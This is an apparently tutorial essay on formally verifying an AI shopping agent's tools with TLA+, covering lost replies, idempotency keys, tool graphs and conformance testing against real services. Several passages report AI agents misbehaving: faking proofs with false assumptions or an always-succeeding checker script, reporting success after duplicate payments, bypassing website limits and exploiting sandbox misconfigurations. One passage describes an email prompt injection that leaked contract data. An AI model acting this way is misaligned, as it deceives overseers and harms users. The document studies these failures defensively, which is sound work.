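Apalache, another model checker for TLA+, doesn't visit states one at a time. It turns the question into a formula and passes it to Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. To find a violation after $k$ steps, the formula is

$$\mathit{Init}(s_0) \land \mathit{Next}(s_0, s_1) \land \dots \land \mathit{Next}(s_{k-1}, s_k) \land \neg\mathit{Inv}(s_k).$$

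If Z3 finds suitable states $s_0$ to $s_k$, they form a counterexample. If no such states exist, no run of $k$ steps ends in a violation. This method can work well when a variable has many possible values. An explicit-state search needs a separate state for each refund amount from $1 to $100, whereas the formula can constrain the amount to that range.

In this mode, a pass covers only runs up to the chosen length. The faulty refund model passes with a limit of two calls, because the double refund takes three. In the repaired model with twenty orders, every reachable state is at most 21 calls from the start (one to verify the customer and one for each order), so a limit of 21 would cover them all. That limit is easy to find in such a simple model, but usually a developer doesn't know how deep the states go without exploring them. Kuppe also notes that Apalache needs type information, accepts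 only part of the language and doesn't check liveness.

TLC can also pick steps at random, as it did to find the multiple-leader error in ten minutes. Part of the tuning was to start some runs from random states instead of the usual initial state. Random runs are a good way to look for errors before starting a long search, but finding none doesn't prove that the model has none. They can also waste most of their steps. With twenty orders, the refund model's state changes only after a call to `Verify`, and picking at random among 61 calls takes 61 attempts on average to select it.

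### How large the model has to be

The most common response to too many states is to check a smaller model and hope that it shows every kind of error. This can fail badly. Suppose the shop also wants no more than two refunds a day, and treats one run of the model as one day:

$$\sum_{o \in \mathit{Orders}} \mathit{refunds}[o] \le 2$$

With two orders that each allow one refund, the total can't exceed two, so TLC reports a pass even though no tool enforces a daily limit. With three orders, it finds a violation after four calls.

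*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a real TLA+ specification of transactions in MongoDB, a widely used database. The specification allowed one transaction to go through two routers (the servers that pass requests to the database) and read data from a different moment through each. Model checking had missed the error because the checked configuration had only one router. An AI agent found it while trying to prove the specification correct.

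Sometimes, though, a small model is provably enough. In the repaired refund model, `Refund` and `Cancel` depend only on whether the customer is verified and on the order concerned. If we take any run with a million orders and delete the calls on all but one of them, the remaining calls are therefore still a possible run, with the same effect on that order. So if any order could receive two refunds in the large model, a model with a single order would show the same violation. The single-order model has four states, and checking `AtMostOnce` on it shows whether the invariant holds for any number of orders.

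The same argument shows that checking the daily limit requires a model with three orders. If a larger model allows more than two refunds in a day, deleting the calls on all but three of the refunded orders still leaves three refunds. The size beyond which larger models can't reveal new violations is called the cutoff. It is one order for `AtMostOnce` and three for the daily limit.

The deletion argument works only if the remaining calls would still succeed without the deleted ones. Suppose the shop adds a guard for the daily limit but exempts customers with at least ten orders. In a model with three orders, the exemption never applies, so the rule passes, but a real customer with ten orders can get unlimited refunds. Before relying on a small model, a developer should look for counts, thresholds and any guard on one order that reads the records of another. No algorithm can decide for every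 kind of system whether a rule that holds at small sizes holds at all sizes, so someone has to make this argument for each model.

### Inductive invariants

A proof can cover every size without a cutoff and without visiting any states. It needs an inductive invariant, which is a condition $I$ that meets three requirements:

$$\mathit{Init} \Rightarrow I \qquad\quad I \land \mathit{Next} \Rightarrow I' \qquad\quad I \Rightarrow \mathit{Inv}$$

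The condition is true at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies the safety rule. The condition and the rule are therefore true throughout every run.

In the repaired model, `AtMostOnce` is itself inductive. No order has a refund at the start. `Refund` adds one only if the order's count is zero, `Cancel` raises a count of zero to one and leaves a count of one unchanged, and the other calls don't change the count. So if every order has at most one refund before a call, the same is true afterwards, regardless of the number of orders.

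Usually the rule is too weak to be inductive. In the cancel-only shop, imagine an open order that already has one refund. It satisfies `AtMostOnce`, but cancelling it pays a second time. No run ever reaches such a state, and the proof has to show why, which takes a stronger condition:

```
Strong == \A o \in Orders :
            refunds[o] = IF status[o] = "open" THEN 0 ELSE 1
```

This says that open orders have no refund and cancelled orders have exactly one. Every call preserves it, and it implies `AtMostOnce`.

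TLC can help find the stronger condition. Kuppe's slides describe a trick in which the developer uses the candidate as the starting condition, so TLC begins from every state that satisfies it, reachable or not. With `AtMostOnce` as the candidate for the cancel-only shop, and refund counts restricted to a small range, TLC would immediately report an open order with one refund and the cancellation that breaks the rule. If too many states satisfy the candidate, TLC can start from a random sample. Either way, TLC tests the candidate only on a small model. To cover all sizes, the developer writes a proof and uses TLAPS, the TLA+ Proof System, to check each step.

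Such proofs take so much work that few engineers write them. *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* observes that users would rather run TLC for days.

AI models are beginning to automate proofs about system specifications. Cheng and colleagues gave OpenAI models 70 properties to prove, taken from 12 specifications of protocols and real systems, each 356 to 1,840 lines long. The models received no intermediate steps, but they could run TLC, Apalache and TLAPS repeatedly within a budget. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of the 70 properties (44.3 per cent) in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Sol's three attempts at the whole set cost $329 in total, or about $11 for each property proved.

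The test is deliberately hard, since Cheng and colleagues remove problems once models can solve them easily. A typical set of business tools should be easier, as the refund model has about thirty lines and its rule needs no strengthening. Larger systems remain difficult. Sol proved all 15 properties of one cache protocol but none of the 18 for ZooKeeper, a service that helps distributed programs coordinate.

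Most failed attempts were incomplete proofs, in which the model either didn't find a strong enough invariant or didn't connect its partial results to the goal. In about another quarter, it handed the whole problem to an automatic prover without breaking it into manageable parts. The choice of invariant mattered a lot. On ZooKeeper's two rules about leaders, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote roughly 13,000 lines and proved neither. Astra proved both after finding a simpler way to describe which votes count as support for a leader.

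When a proof fails, the developer can't tell whether the rule is false or the prover just couldn't find a proof, whereas a counterexample from TLC shows that the rule is false. A proof written by an LLM can also pass the check without being valid. Cheng and colleagues caught agents adding a false assumption from which anything follows, citing a lemma whose proof they had left out, and replacing the proof checker with a script that always reported success. A developer who has an LLM write the proof should therefore keep the specification and the rule read-only, reject new assumptions and unproved lemmas, and run the final check with a fresh copy of TLAPS.

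## What the model leaves out

TLC visits only the states that `Next` leads to, so if the model has no step for something that can happen in the real service, TLC never explores its consequences. The repaired refund model with twenty orders has about 3.5 billion reachable states, but none of them follows from a lost reply.

### The lost reply

In that model, one variable stands for both the refund and the shop's record of it. Real shops usually pay refunds through an outside provider, over a network. If the provider pays the customer but its reply never arrives, the shop's record still shows no refund. When the agent tries again, the guard allows the call and the provider pays a second time.

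To represent this, the model needs another variable, `paid[o]`, which counts the payments the provider has made on order `o`. `Refund` and `Cancel` now add one to `paid[o]` whenever they add one to `refunds[o]`. That isn't enough to reveal the error, because the two counts always agree and TLC finds the same ten states as before. The model also needs a step in which they come apart:

```
RefundReplyLost(o) ==
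  /\ verified /\ refunds[o] = 0
  /\ paid' = [paid EXCEPT ![o] = @ + 1]
  /\ UNCHANGED <<verified, status, refunds>>

PaidOnce == \A o \in Orders : paid[o] <= 1
```

An environment step is a change of state that the agent did not cause. The agent did call `Refund`, but it did not lose the reply, and `RefundReplyLost` combines the two for brevity. Once `Next` includes this step, TLC finds a violation in three calls:

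| Call | `paid[1]` | `refunds[1]` |
|---|---|---|
| `Verify` | 0 | 0 |
| `Refund(1)`, reply lost | 1 | 0 |
| `Refund(1)` | 2 | 1 |

The shop's own count never exceeds one, so `AtMostOnce` stays true even though the customer receives two payments. The developer therefore has to change the rule as well as the model, which is why `PaidOnce` refers to the provider's payments.

The usual fix is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. The provider carries out at most one request with each key and returns the original result for any repeat. If the shop uses the order number as the key, every payment step in the model sets `paid[o]` to 1 instead of adding 1 to it. TLC then finds 17 reachable states and no error.

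The key must be the same for every request that could pay out money for the same order. If `Refund` and `Cancel` used different keys, the agent could lose the reply to a refund, cancel the order and trigger a second payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) computes a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time window. In the shop, this method would give a refund and a cancellation different keys. It would also give a new key to a second agent, or to the same agent an hour later.

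### Retries, delays and half-finished work

An agent could also check the provider's records before it retries. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 runs with nine LLMs and six simulated services, including billing and email. The instructions normally told the agent to do everything exactly once. When a write took effect but its reply was lost, the six strongest LLMs repeated the write in only 0.5 per cent of runs, because they almost always checked first.

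The agents did much worse when the original request was still in transit. The check found nothing, so the agent sent the request again, and both requests took effect in 56 per cent of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, which produces no error message, 74 per cent of runs ended with a duplicate. In 90 per cent of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported success. Li introduced these faults deliberately, so the figures show how agents cope with them but not how often they occur.

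Li also proves that an agent can't solve the problem of delayed requests by checking the records, however often it checks. Suppose a request times out, and the agent always finishes its task within time $T$ if the request was never carried out, which requires sending it again. Now suppose the request is instead carried out after a delay $\delta$, and that changes take time $\lambda$ to appear in the records. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, the agent sees the same thing in both cases until it has retried, so it also retries in the second case and the request is carried out twice.

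Waiting works if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99 per cent of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got 84 per cent right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When every write accepted a key and the software attached it automatically, 94 per cent were right and the average run took a minute and a half. The remaining errors happened when the first attempt had no key or the LLM changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The shop's software should therefore set the key itself.

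Each fault needs its own environment step, and the choice of steps can decide whether a repair passes the check:

| What goes wrong | Environment step to add | Does checking before a retry prevent a duplicate? | Does reusing the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply is lost after the payment | The provider pays, but the shop's record stays the same | Yes, if the provider's records are up to date | Yes |
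| The request is delayed | The provider pays after the agent's next call | No | Yes |
| The network delivers the request twice | The provider carries out a finished request again | No | Yes |
| A batch of refunds stops halfway | The provider pays only some of the orders | Yes, if the check covers every order | Yes, if the provider resumes the batch |

Suppose the developer changes the guard to read `paid[o]` instead of `refunds[o]`. TLC reports no error if the model has only the lost-reply step, but it finds one if the model also has a step for delayed requests. In that case, the agent verifies the customer, sends a refund request that gets delayed, and sends it again, and then the delayed request arrives.

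### Other people and other agents

A colleague might refund order 1 by hand on the provider's website. In the model, this is an environment step that adds one to `paid[1]` but doesn't change the shop's record. The colleague's refund didn't use the key, so when the agent later refunds the same order, the provider receives a new key and pays again.

The keyed model above would miss this error even with the new step, because it sets `paid[o]` to 1 regardless of who paid before. That shortcut is accurate only if every payment uses the key. The developer needs a separate variable that records which keys the provider has received.

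The models so far treat each guard and its tool call as one indivisible step, so they also leave out changes that other people make between the two. In the shared-folder example, the guard might find that the link is closed, a colleague might open it, and the agent might then add the payroll file. To check for this sequence, the developer splits `AddPayroll` into a step that reads the link's status and a later step that adds the file, so that TLC can place the colleague's step between them. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues include such conflicts in their list of faults, but only when the outdated call fails. An outdated call that succeeds is more dangerous. One repair is a conditional write, which the service carries out only if the record hasn't changed since the agent's software read it.

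### Hostile instructions in tool results

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page that the agent will read. In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one skill that reads an inbox and another that sends email. The user asked it to check the messages and "handle what's needed". In one message, an attacker asked for a summary of the emails about an audit. The agent sent contract amounts and supplier names to the attacker. When the researchers repeated the test without the sending skill, the agent refused.

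The model treats the agent as free to choose its calls, which already covers an attacker's influence on which calls it makes. But the model doesn't record where the contents of a call came from. Whether a command or an email body is dangerous often depends on its source, which the text alone may not reveal.

A model can represent hostile input by labelling each stored item with its source and adding adversary steps, which are deliberate changes by an attacker. An adversary step could write hostile text into any field that outsiders can edit, such as a product review. The rule would then be that text labelled as coming from outsiders never becomes part of a command. The labels need to be quite detailed. *Causality Laundering* (2026) points out that a single label on a whole tool result can't show which field contained the untrusted text. An order record, for instance, may combine a trusted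 price with a note written by a stranger.

The refund model treats a refused call as a step that changes nothing, but the agent may learn from the refusal that a record exists or that a limit applies, and it can pass this on in its next email. Checking a rule about leaks therefore requires the model to store what the agent has learned from refusals.

### Tools that change after the check

A passed check covers only the tools that were in the model at the time. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a database tool and a GitHub client. Its vetting rules reject any tool that both reads sensitive data and sends data outside. Each tool does only one of these, so both pass, but an agent with access to both can read a sensitive record and post it. Li and colleagues found 612 risky chains among 13,598 skills that a marketplace had labelled clean. In 84 of those chains, a second scanner had also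 rated every skill safe.

If the existing tools stay the same, adding a tool can only add steps. Let $R_T$ be the set of states that a free-choice agent can reach with the set of tools $T$. Then

$$T \subseteq T' \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_T \subseteq R_{T'}.$$

Adding a tool can break an invariant but can't repair one that already fails. A developer who knows which tools the agent might get can therefore check them all at once, and if the invariants hold, they also hold for any subset of those tools. If a tool was unknown at the time of the check, the developer has to run the check again before letting the agent use it.

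A tool's behavior can also change while its name stays the same, for example when its owner updates the server. Zheng and Zhang advise readers to treat their results on agent protocols as evidence about particular versions. The developer should likewise record which version of each tool the model describes, and test the live service to find out whether it still behaves that way.

### Effects outside the tools

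A tool call can have consequences that no tool description mentions. Suppose `Refund` stores a note with each order, and every night an old script pays any order whose note contains the word "approved". The agent has no tool that runs the script, but it can trigger a payment by writing "approved" in a note. To capture this, the model must include the note as a variable and the script as an environment step.

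Omissions like this are hard to find because nothing in the agent's code mentions the script. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover shared files, environment variables or other external state. The shop's developer could look up what else reads each record that the agent's tools write.

### Tools that run code

The developer could fix each omission so far by adding a few variables and steps to the model. But a shell runs any command the LLM writes, so it has no finite list of effects. The developer could classify commands as harmless or dangerous, but no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

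Reachability is undecidable in general for an agent that can run arbitrary code. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given script ever deletes the order database would solve this problem. For any program that doesn't touch the database, one could write a script that runs the program and then deletes the database. The script deletes the database exactly when the program stops. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could list their states, but a single kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ possible contents.

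Checking a whole agent is undecidable when its tools can perform unlimited computation. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* mentions undecidability as a reason why such checking isn't realistic, but connects it with the unpredictability of LLMs. Unpredictability alone doesn't cause the difficulty, since TLC can check a free-choice agent, which is as unpredictable as an agent can be.

### Closing the environment

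A developer can avoid the problem by limiting what the code can affect. If a shell runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the network or the shop's records, its commands can't change any variable in the refund model. The model can leave out the shell, just as it could leave out `GetOrder`. Leaving it out is no longer accurate if another tool can upload files from the sandbox, because the shell may have put anything in them.

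The other approach is to replace the shell with narrower tools, such as one that runs a fixed set of tests and one that exports a report. Doshi and colleagues argue for single-task agents because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do. They accept that single-task agents are less autonomous and less useful. That seems acceptable for an agent that handles refunds, but a coding agent would lose much of its value without a shell.

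A browser is almost as hard to model as a shell, because every form on every website is effectively another tool. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use, and the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

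Someone also has to check that the sandbox works as assumed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent evaluations that found several sandbox misconfigurations the company's LLMs had used. None led to a compromise of outside systems. If a model leaves out the shell because of the sandbox, such a misconfiguration would invalidate a passing result, and TLC could not detect it.

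### How many environment steps to include

A developer can keep the agent's steps separate from accidents and attacks, as Zheng and Zhang do in their models of protocols:

```
Next == AgentStep \/ EnvironmentStep \/ AdversaryStep
```

The developer can then easily run TLC three times, first with only the agent's steps, then with the environment's added, and finally with the adversary's added too. If the rule fails in the first run, the tools are unsafe even when everything works normally. The original `Cancel` fails this way. The repaired version passes the first run but fails the second because of the lost reply. If a rule fails only in the third run, the failure requires an attacker, so the developer may want to fix it in a different place, such as the filter on incoming messages.

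A pass gives false assurance if the model has too few environment steps, while too many make TLC report problems that can't occur. For example, a step that lets colleagues refund an order by hand might let them do so twice, and `PaidOnce` would then fail before the agent had done anything. The refund model can also cause false alarms because it has no clock, so a delayed request may arrive after any number of steps. Even if the provider guarantees to drop requests after a minute, TLC will still report a double payment for an agent that waits two minutes before checking.

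The developer can limit accidents with a counter, for example by allowing one lost reply per run. This reduces the number of states, but a pass then covers only runs with at most one lost reply.

A missing step is the worse mistake because, like a formula that is too weak, it lets the check pass and gives nobody a reason to investigate. So it makes sense to include an accident in the model unless the provider's documentation rules it out. But a step that lets any record change to any value would make nearly every rule fail, and the developer would learn nothing.

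### Searching a graph of tools instead

*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* suggests giving up on full state searches for most agents. It proposes representing the agents, tools, permissions and data flows as a graph, then checking whether any path leads from an untrusted source to a powerful tool. A company could repeat this check whenever the system changes. The post argues that the dangerous paths often come from agents that make different assumptions about the data they share, and that a formal specification rarely captures these assumptions.

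Graph queries can cover far more programs than hand-written models can. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) built graphs automatically from the source code of 5,399 agent programs, in a median of 14 seconds each. It found 238 programs in which text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool. In a sample of 100 reports, 73 were real risks. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but the tool was fairly harmless, such as a read-only database query. The software missed 9 risks among 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, mainly because the programs wrapped commands in unusual ways or chose their tools while running.

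A graph that connects tools too freely produces mostly useless paths. When Li and colleagues linked skills just because one's output had a suitable type for another's input, they got more than a million links among 1,062 skills. They tried attacks on a sample of these links, and only 18 per cent worked. Their own method also requires that the agent can see the output and control the input, and 86 per cent of attacks on the resulting chains worked with the same LLM. The comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because those chains came from a larger collection and had passed a review by an LLM, unlike the sampled links.

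Graph queries can express rules about where data may go, but most can't express rules that depend on stored values. For example, the query language in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) uses "and" and "or" to combine statements that one item depends on another. It can't express whether an order has already been refunded. In a graph of the shop, `Refund` and `Cancel` both lead to the payment provider, before and after the developer repairs `Cancel`. The two versions therefore have the same graph, and no query can distinguish them. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which uses a graph to find risky combinations of services, also notes that a path through the tools doesn't determine whether a run is safe, because safety depends on the information, permissions and state involved.

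The methods differ in what their graphs contain. TLC also searches a graph for a path to something bad, but its nodes are states instead of tools. Li and colleagues' method falls in between because, as it follows a path, it records whether it is tracking private data and whether that data has reached another skill, much as a monitor variable would. Adding the refund count for every order would make it a state search.

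A graph is more practical for a marketplace with thousands of skills, or for a company mainly worried about leaks. A shop that must not pay twice needs a state search, but a graph can still help the developer decide what to model. If someone had listed the colleague's website and the nightly script, the graph would show that both can trigger a payment, as can `Refund` and `Cancel`, and the developer would know to put all four in the same model.

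## Testing the model against the real service

A developer can include every tool and every accident in the model and still describe one of them wrongly. Conformance is agreement between what the model allows and what the real service does, and it can fail in two directions:

| Mismatch | In the shop | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| The service does something the model doesn't allow | Cancelling a refunded order pays the customer again, but the model has no such payment | TLC may report no error for an agent that can pay twice |
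| The model allows something the service never does | The model contains the second payment, but the service checks for earlier refunds | TLC reports a double refund that can't happen |

Only behaviour that is missing from the model makes a pass unsafe. Let $B_{\mathit{service}}$ be the set of runs the service can produce and $B_{\mathit{model}}$ the set the model allows. If

$$B_{\mathit{service}} \subseteq B_{\mathit{model}},$$

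then a safety rule that holds in every run of the model also holds in every run of the service. The free-choice agent covers every LLM for the same reason. Extra behaviour in the model causes only false alarms.

On its engineering blog, MongoDB (2025) describes two ways to look for mismatches between the model and the service. One is to record what the service does and check that the model allows it. The other is to take behavior from the model and check that the service does the same.

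### Checking recorded runs against the model

A trace is a log of one run, and trace validation checks whether the model could have produced it. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, explain how to do this with TLC:

1. Programmers add lines to the service's code that log each step and the new values of some variables.
2. They run the service and merge the logs from its different parts in order of time.
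3. They add a line counter to the model, and allow a step only if it agrees with the next line of the log.
4. TLC searches for a path through the model that agrees with the whole log. If there isn't one, the programmers look at the longest stretch that TLC could match.

Suppose the shop's developer has repaired `Cancel` in the model but not in the service, and a run leaves this log:

| Line | Step | `refunds[1]` afterwards |
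|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Verify` | 0 |
| 2 | `Refund(1)` | 1 |
| 3 | `Cancel(1)` | 2 |

TLC matches the first two lines of the log but cannot match the third, because in the repaired model the cancellation leaves the count at 1. If the log contained only step names, TLC could fill in any values the model allows. It would use a count of 1 and accept the log, and the developer would not learn about the second payment.

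Cirstea and colleagues warn that incomplete traces can pass wrongly in this way. Incomplete traces also slow the search. One of their logs recorded 90 steps of two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. TLC explored 91 states when the log contained everything, but when it contained only the names of the steps, a breadth-first search hadn't finished after an hour.

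Trace validation found mismatches in every program tested. Some were bugs in the program, such as a coordinator that counts "ready" messages without noting who sent them, so it can count a resent message twice and commit too early. In another case the model was too strict because it didn't let a computer send a message to itself. Other mismatches arose only because the program took two steps where the model took one.

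Differences in step size between the model and the real system can be hard to fix afterwards. In 2020, MongoDB's engineers spent ten weeks on trace validation for their database server, and their traces never matched the model. In the model, one server stopped being the leader at the same moment another took over, but the real servers did this in two steps. The engineers also needed a month to work out how to log a consistent set of values from a multithreaded program. MongoDB now recommends modelling events that are easy to observe, such as network messages. This advice suits models of an agent's tools, because the agent's software already handles each tool call and its reply.

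Recorded runs can only reveal mismatches that have already occurred. If no customer has yet cancelled a refunded order, a model that is wrong about that case will still match the shop's logs.

### Generating tests from the model

In model-based testing, the developer uses the model to decide what to try:

1. Pick a state of the model and a call to make in it.
2. Make the calls that bring the real service into that state.
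3. Make the chosen call on the service, and work out from the model what should happen.
4. Compare the two results.

To test `Cancel`, the developer could start from the state where order 1 is open and has one refund, which the service reaches after `Verify` and `Refund(1)`. If `Cancel(1)` then pays the customer again, the service doesn't match the repaired model.

For the case it covers, a test like this checks whether the service does anything the model doesn't allow, such as the second payment, and whether the model allows anything the service doesn't do, such as a cancellation without a payment. The method is less suited to accidents like a delayed request, since a tester usually can't cause one on the provider's network.

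In the same 2020 project, another MongoDB engineer generated tests for code that merges conflicting edits to a list. He translated about 1,000 lines of C++ into TLA+ in two weeks. With three users who each made one edit to a list of three items, the model had 4,913 possible runs, and a program turned each one into a test. The tests covered every branch of the code, compared with 21 per cent for the team's handwritten tests and 92 per cent for millions of randomly generated inputs.

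### Amazon's tests of S3

The Amazon Simple Storage Service (S3) is a far larger case, with more than 500 trillion stored objects and an API of 96 operations. Jaber, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *High Fidelity Models for Large Scale Stateful Services* how they built a model of S3's behaviour and test the service against it. The study is about whether an API does what a model predicts and involves no agent or LLM, but it gives an idea of how much work an accurate model of a commercial service can take.

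The model is a simple Java program that stores objects in memory and handles one request at a time. The testing software sends each request to S3 first, then to the model, and compares every part of the two replies. The model can't predict some values, such as the identifiers S3 generates, so the software copies them from the real reply into the model. If a request contains several errors, the model returns every error message that would be acceptable. The software also identifies which one a given version of S3 returns, because customers' programs may depend on it.

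Even reading an object is complicated, because the `GetObject` operation has 21 inputs and its result also depends on the state of the storage. Suppose a customer asks for the first 5,242,881 bytes of an object and its checksum, a number used to detect damaged data. The reply includes the checksum if the object is no longer than that, or if the customer uploaded it in parts and the first part had exactly that length. Otherwise, the reply leaves the checksum out. Jaber and colleagues estimate that `GetObject` has at least $10^{25}$ meaningfully different combinations of inputs and states.

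### Predicate abstraction

That figure already counts similar values as one. For example, S3 rejects every bucket name longer than 63 characters, so a few such names are enough to test the rejection. (A bucket is a container for objects, and a key is an object's name within it.) Predicate abstraction describes each request and state by the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, called predicates. Each set of answers is a scenario, and the software tests one request per scenario.

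Jaber and colleagues explain the method with a simplified `GetObject` that has three inputs: a bucket, a key and a checksum setting. They ask six questions:

- Is the bucket name valid?
- Does the bucket exist?
- Is the key valid?
- Does the key exist in that bucket?
- Does the request include a checksum setting?
- Is the setting valid?

Six questions have $2^6 = 64$ possible sets of answers, but many contradict themselves. A key can't exist in a bucket that doesn't exist, and a bucket with an invalid name can't exist either. The engineers write these constraints as a logical formula, and a solver lists the sets of answers that satisfy it. For the simplified operation, 21 remain:

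| Bucket | Possible keys | Possible checksum settings | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | Existing, missing or invalid | Absent, valid or invalid | 9 |
| Valid name, but no such bucket | Missing or invalid | Absent, valid or invalid | 6 |
| Invalid name | Missing or invalid | Absent, valid or invalid | 6 |

Only two of the 21 requests succeed, those for an existing key with the checksum setting either absent or valid.

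One request per scenario is enough only if the questions are detailed enough. Let $\alpha(r,s)$ be the answers for request $r$ in state $s$, and let $\beta$ be the kind of reply, such as "success" or "no such bucket". The questions are adequate if

$$\alpha(r,s) = \alpha(r',s') \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta(\mathit{reply}(r,s)) = \beta(\mathit{reply}(r',s')).$$

This resembles the condition for putting two argument values into one class in the refund model. Nobody can test it for every request, so the engineers rely on their knowledge of S3 to choose the questions.

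### The first-error assumption and the planner

Most scenarios contain errors, and many of these tests would be redundant. Jaber and colleagues assume that S3 stops at the first error it finds and ignores the rest of the request, which they call the first-error hypothesis. If it is true, requests with one error show whether each mistake gets the right reply, and requests with two errors show which mistake S3 checks first. Requests with three or more errors add nothing, and leaving them out reduces the number of scenarios for the full `GetObject` from about $10^{25}$ to about $10^{15}$.

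The software also has to bring S3 into the right state for each test. One component, the API-planner, compares the current state with the one the scenario requires and chooses the next request. If the scenario reads an existing object but the storage is empty, the planner creates a bucket, puts an object in it, and then reports that the state is ready. These requests also serve as tests, because the software compares S3's reply to each one with the model's.

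The shop's developer could use TLC as the planner, by checking an invariant that says the wanted state never occurs.

### What three hours of testing covers

The software sends about 150,000 requests an hour. At that rate, $10^{15}$ scenarios would take about 760,000 years. Amazon therefore limits each round of tests to three hours, or roughly 432,000 requests, and runs several rounds in parallel. That is enough to test every successful combination of about 15 features, where a feature is an input or some aspect of the state.

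Engineers choose which features to test together. They cover features that affect each other in full, and hold the others at ordinary values. Three of their groups for `GetObject` have these sizes:

| Features tested together | Scenarios with up to two errors | Time at 150,000 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions such as "only if the object has changed" | 9,300 | 4 minutes |
| Partial reads and checksums | 212,400 | 1.5 hours |
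| Encryption keys and object sizes | 1.9 million | 12.5 hours |

Longer tests run in the background and rotate through other combinations, in case features that seem unrelated affect each other after all.

Random testing needs many more requests to cover the same scenarios. 28,457 random requests to `GetObject` reached only 9,040 different scenarios. When Jaber and colleagues restricted the test to eight scenarios, random testing needed 3,200 requests on average to reach them all, while their software needed eight. They defined the scenarios by their own questions, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds more bugs.

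Amazon runs the tests before it releases changes, and they have stopped more than 300 potential regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Jaber and colleagues list the problems found in three projects:

| Project | Problems found | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| S3 itself | 109 | 24 |
| S3 Express One Zone, a type of storage launched in 2023 | 171 | 12 |
| A rewrite of the software that handles S3's requests | 92 | 10 |

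These are Amazon's own counts, but Amazon's other tests had missed all 92 problems in the rewrite, which is good evidence that the method can find problems other tests miss.

The tests send one request at a time, so they would not reveal an error that occurs only when two requests overlap, like the double payment after a delayed request. Amazon checks such cases by other means. The results also depend on categories that engineers chose by hand. If two values in a category behave differently, the software may test the one that works and never try the other. Some categories came from the documentation and from observing S3, but others required expert knowledge of its internals. Jaber and colleagues are trying to learn the categories automatically from the source code and from recorded requests.

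### Whether LLMs can write the model

LLMs can write TLA+ much faster than people can, but the result may not describe the system in question. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark to test this on eleven pieces of real software, with between 175 and 5,360 lines of code each. The LLM usually gets the source code and a list of the actions it must model. The benchmark then scores its model in four phases:

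| Phase | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the text is valid TLA+ |
| Runtime | The share of the model's actions that TLC executes without an error |
| Conformance | The share of logged actions in the real code that the model can match |
| Invariants | The share of the system's known rules that hold in the model |

In 2025, four leading LLMs wrote models of a simple operating-system lock, with conformance scores of 80 to 100 per cent. They did badly on Etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that lets several servers keep identical logs. Given the code and the list of actions, only Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a model that reached the conformance test, and it matched 7.7 per cent of the logged actions.

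The same model satisfied 69 per cent of the invariants, but TLC could execute only a quarter of its actions, and a model that can take few actions has few ways to violate an invariant. The refund model with the misspelt status passed `AtMostOnce` for the same reason, so a developer with an LLM-written model should check conformance before drawing any conclusion from a pass.

The benchmark's makers later tested newer LLMs and reported the results in a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a society of computer systems researchers. Most LLMs scored nearly perfectly on syntax, and runtime scores ranged from 30 to 92 per cent. But the leading LLMs averaged about 46 per cent on conformance and 41 per cent on invariants. When asked to model Etcd, Claude largely reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper.

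One LLM's model of ZooKeeper kept a server's old vote when the server changed its vote. In the real system the new vote replaces the old one, so the model reached states that ZooKeeper never enters. The model also rejected any message from a later round of voting, whereas a real server moves to that round and then handles the message, so it missed states that ZooKeeper enters in every election. An LLM asked to model a payment provider might similarly describe a typical refund API, with a check for earlier refunds that the provider doesn't make.

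Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Specula*, where they apply the benchmark's four measures to five other systems. Specula is software that directs coding agents to write TLA+ models of existing programs, test the models against traces and repair them.

| Who wrote the model | Syntax | Runtime | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 79% | 70% | 84% |
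| The same, with TLA+ tools | 100% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specula with Haiku 4.5, a weaker LLM | 95% | 56% | 51% | 17% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages, because the systems are different. But they show that testing and repair can turn a model that runs into one that conforms, if the LLM is strong enough. Specula also found 62 bugs in the five systems, while Claude Code alone found two. Checking a system with Specula took a median of 3.7 hours and cost $57.

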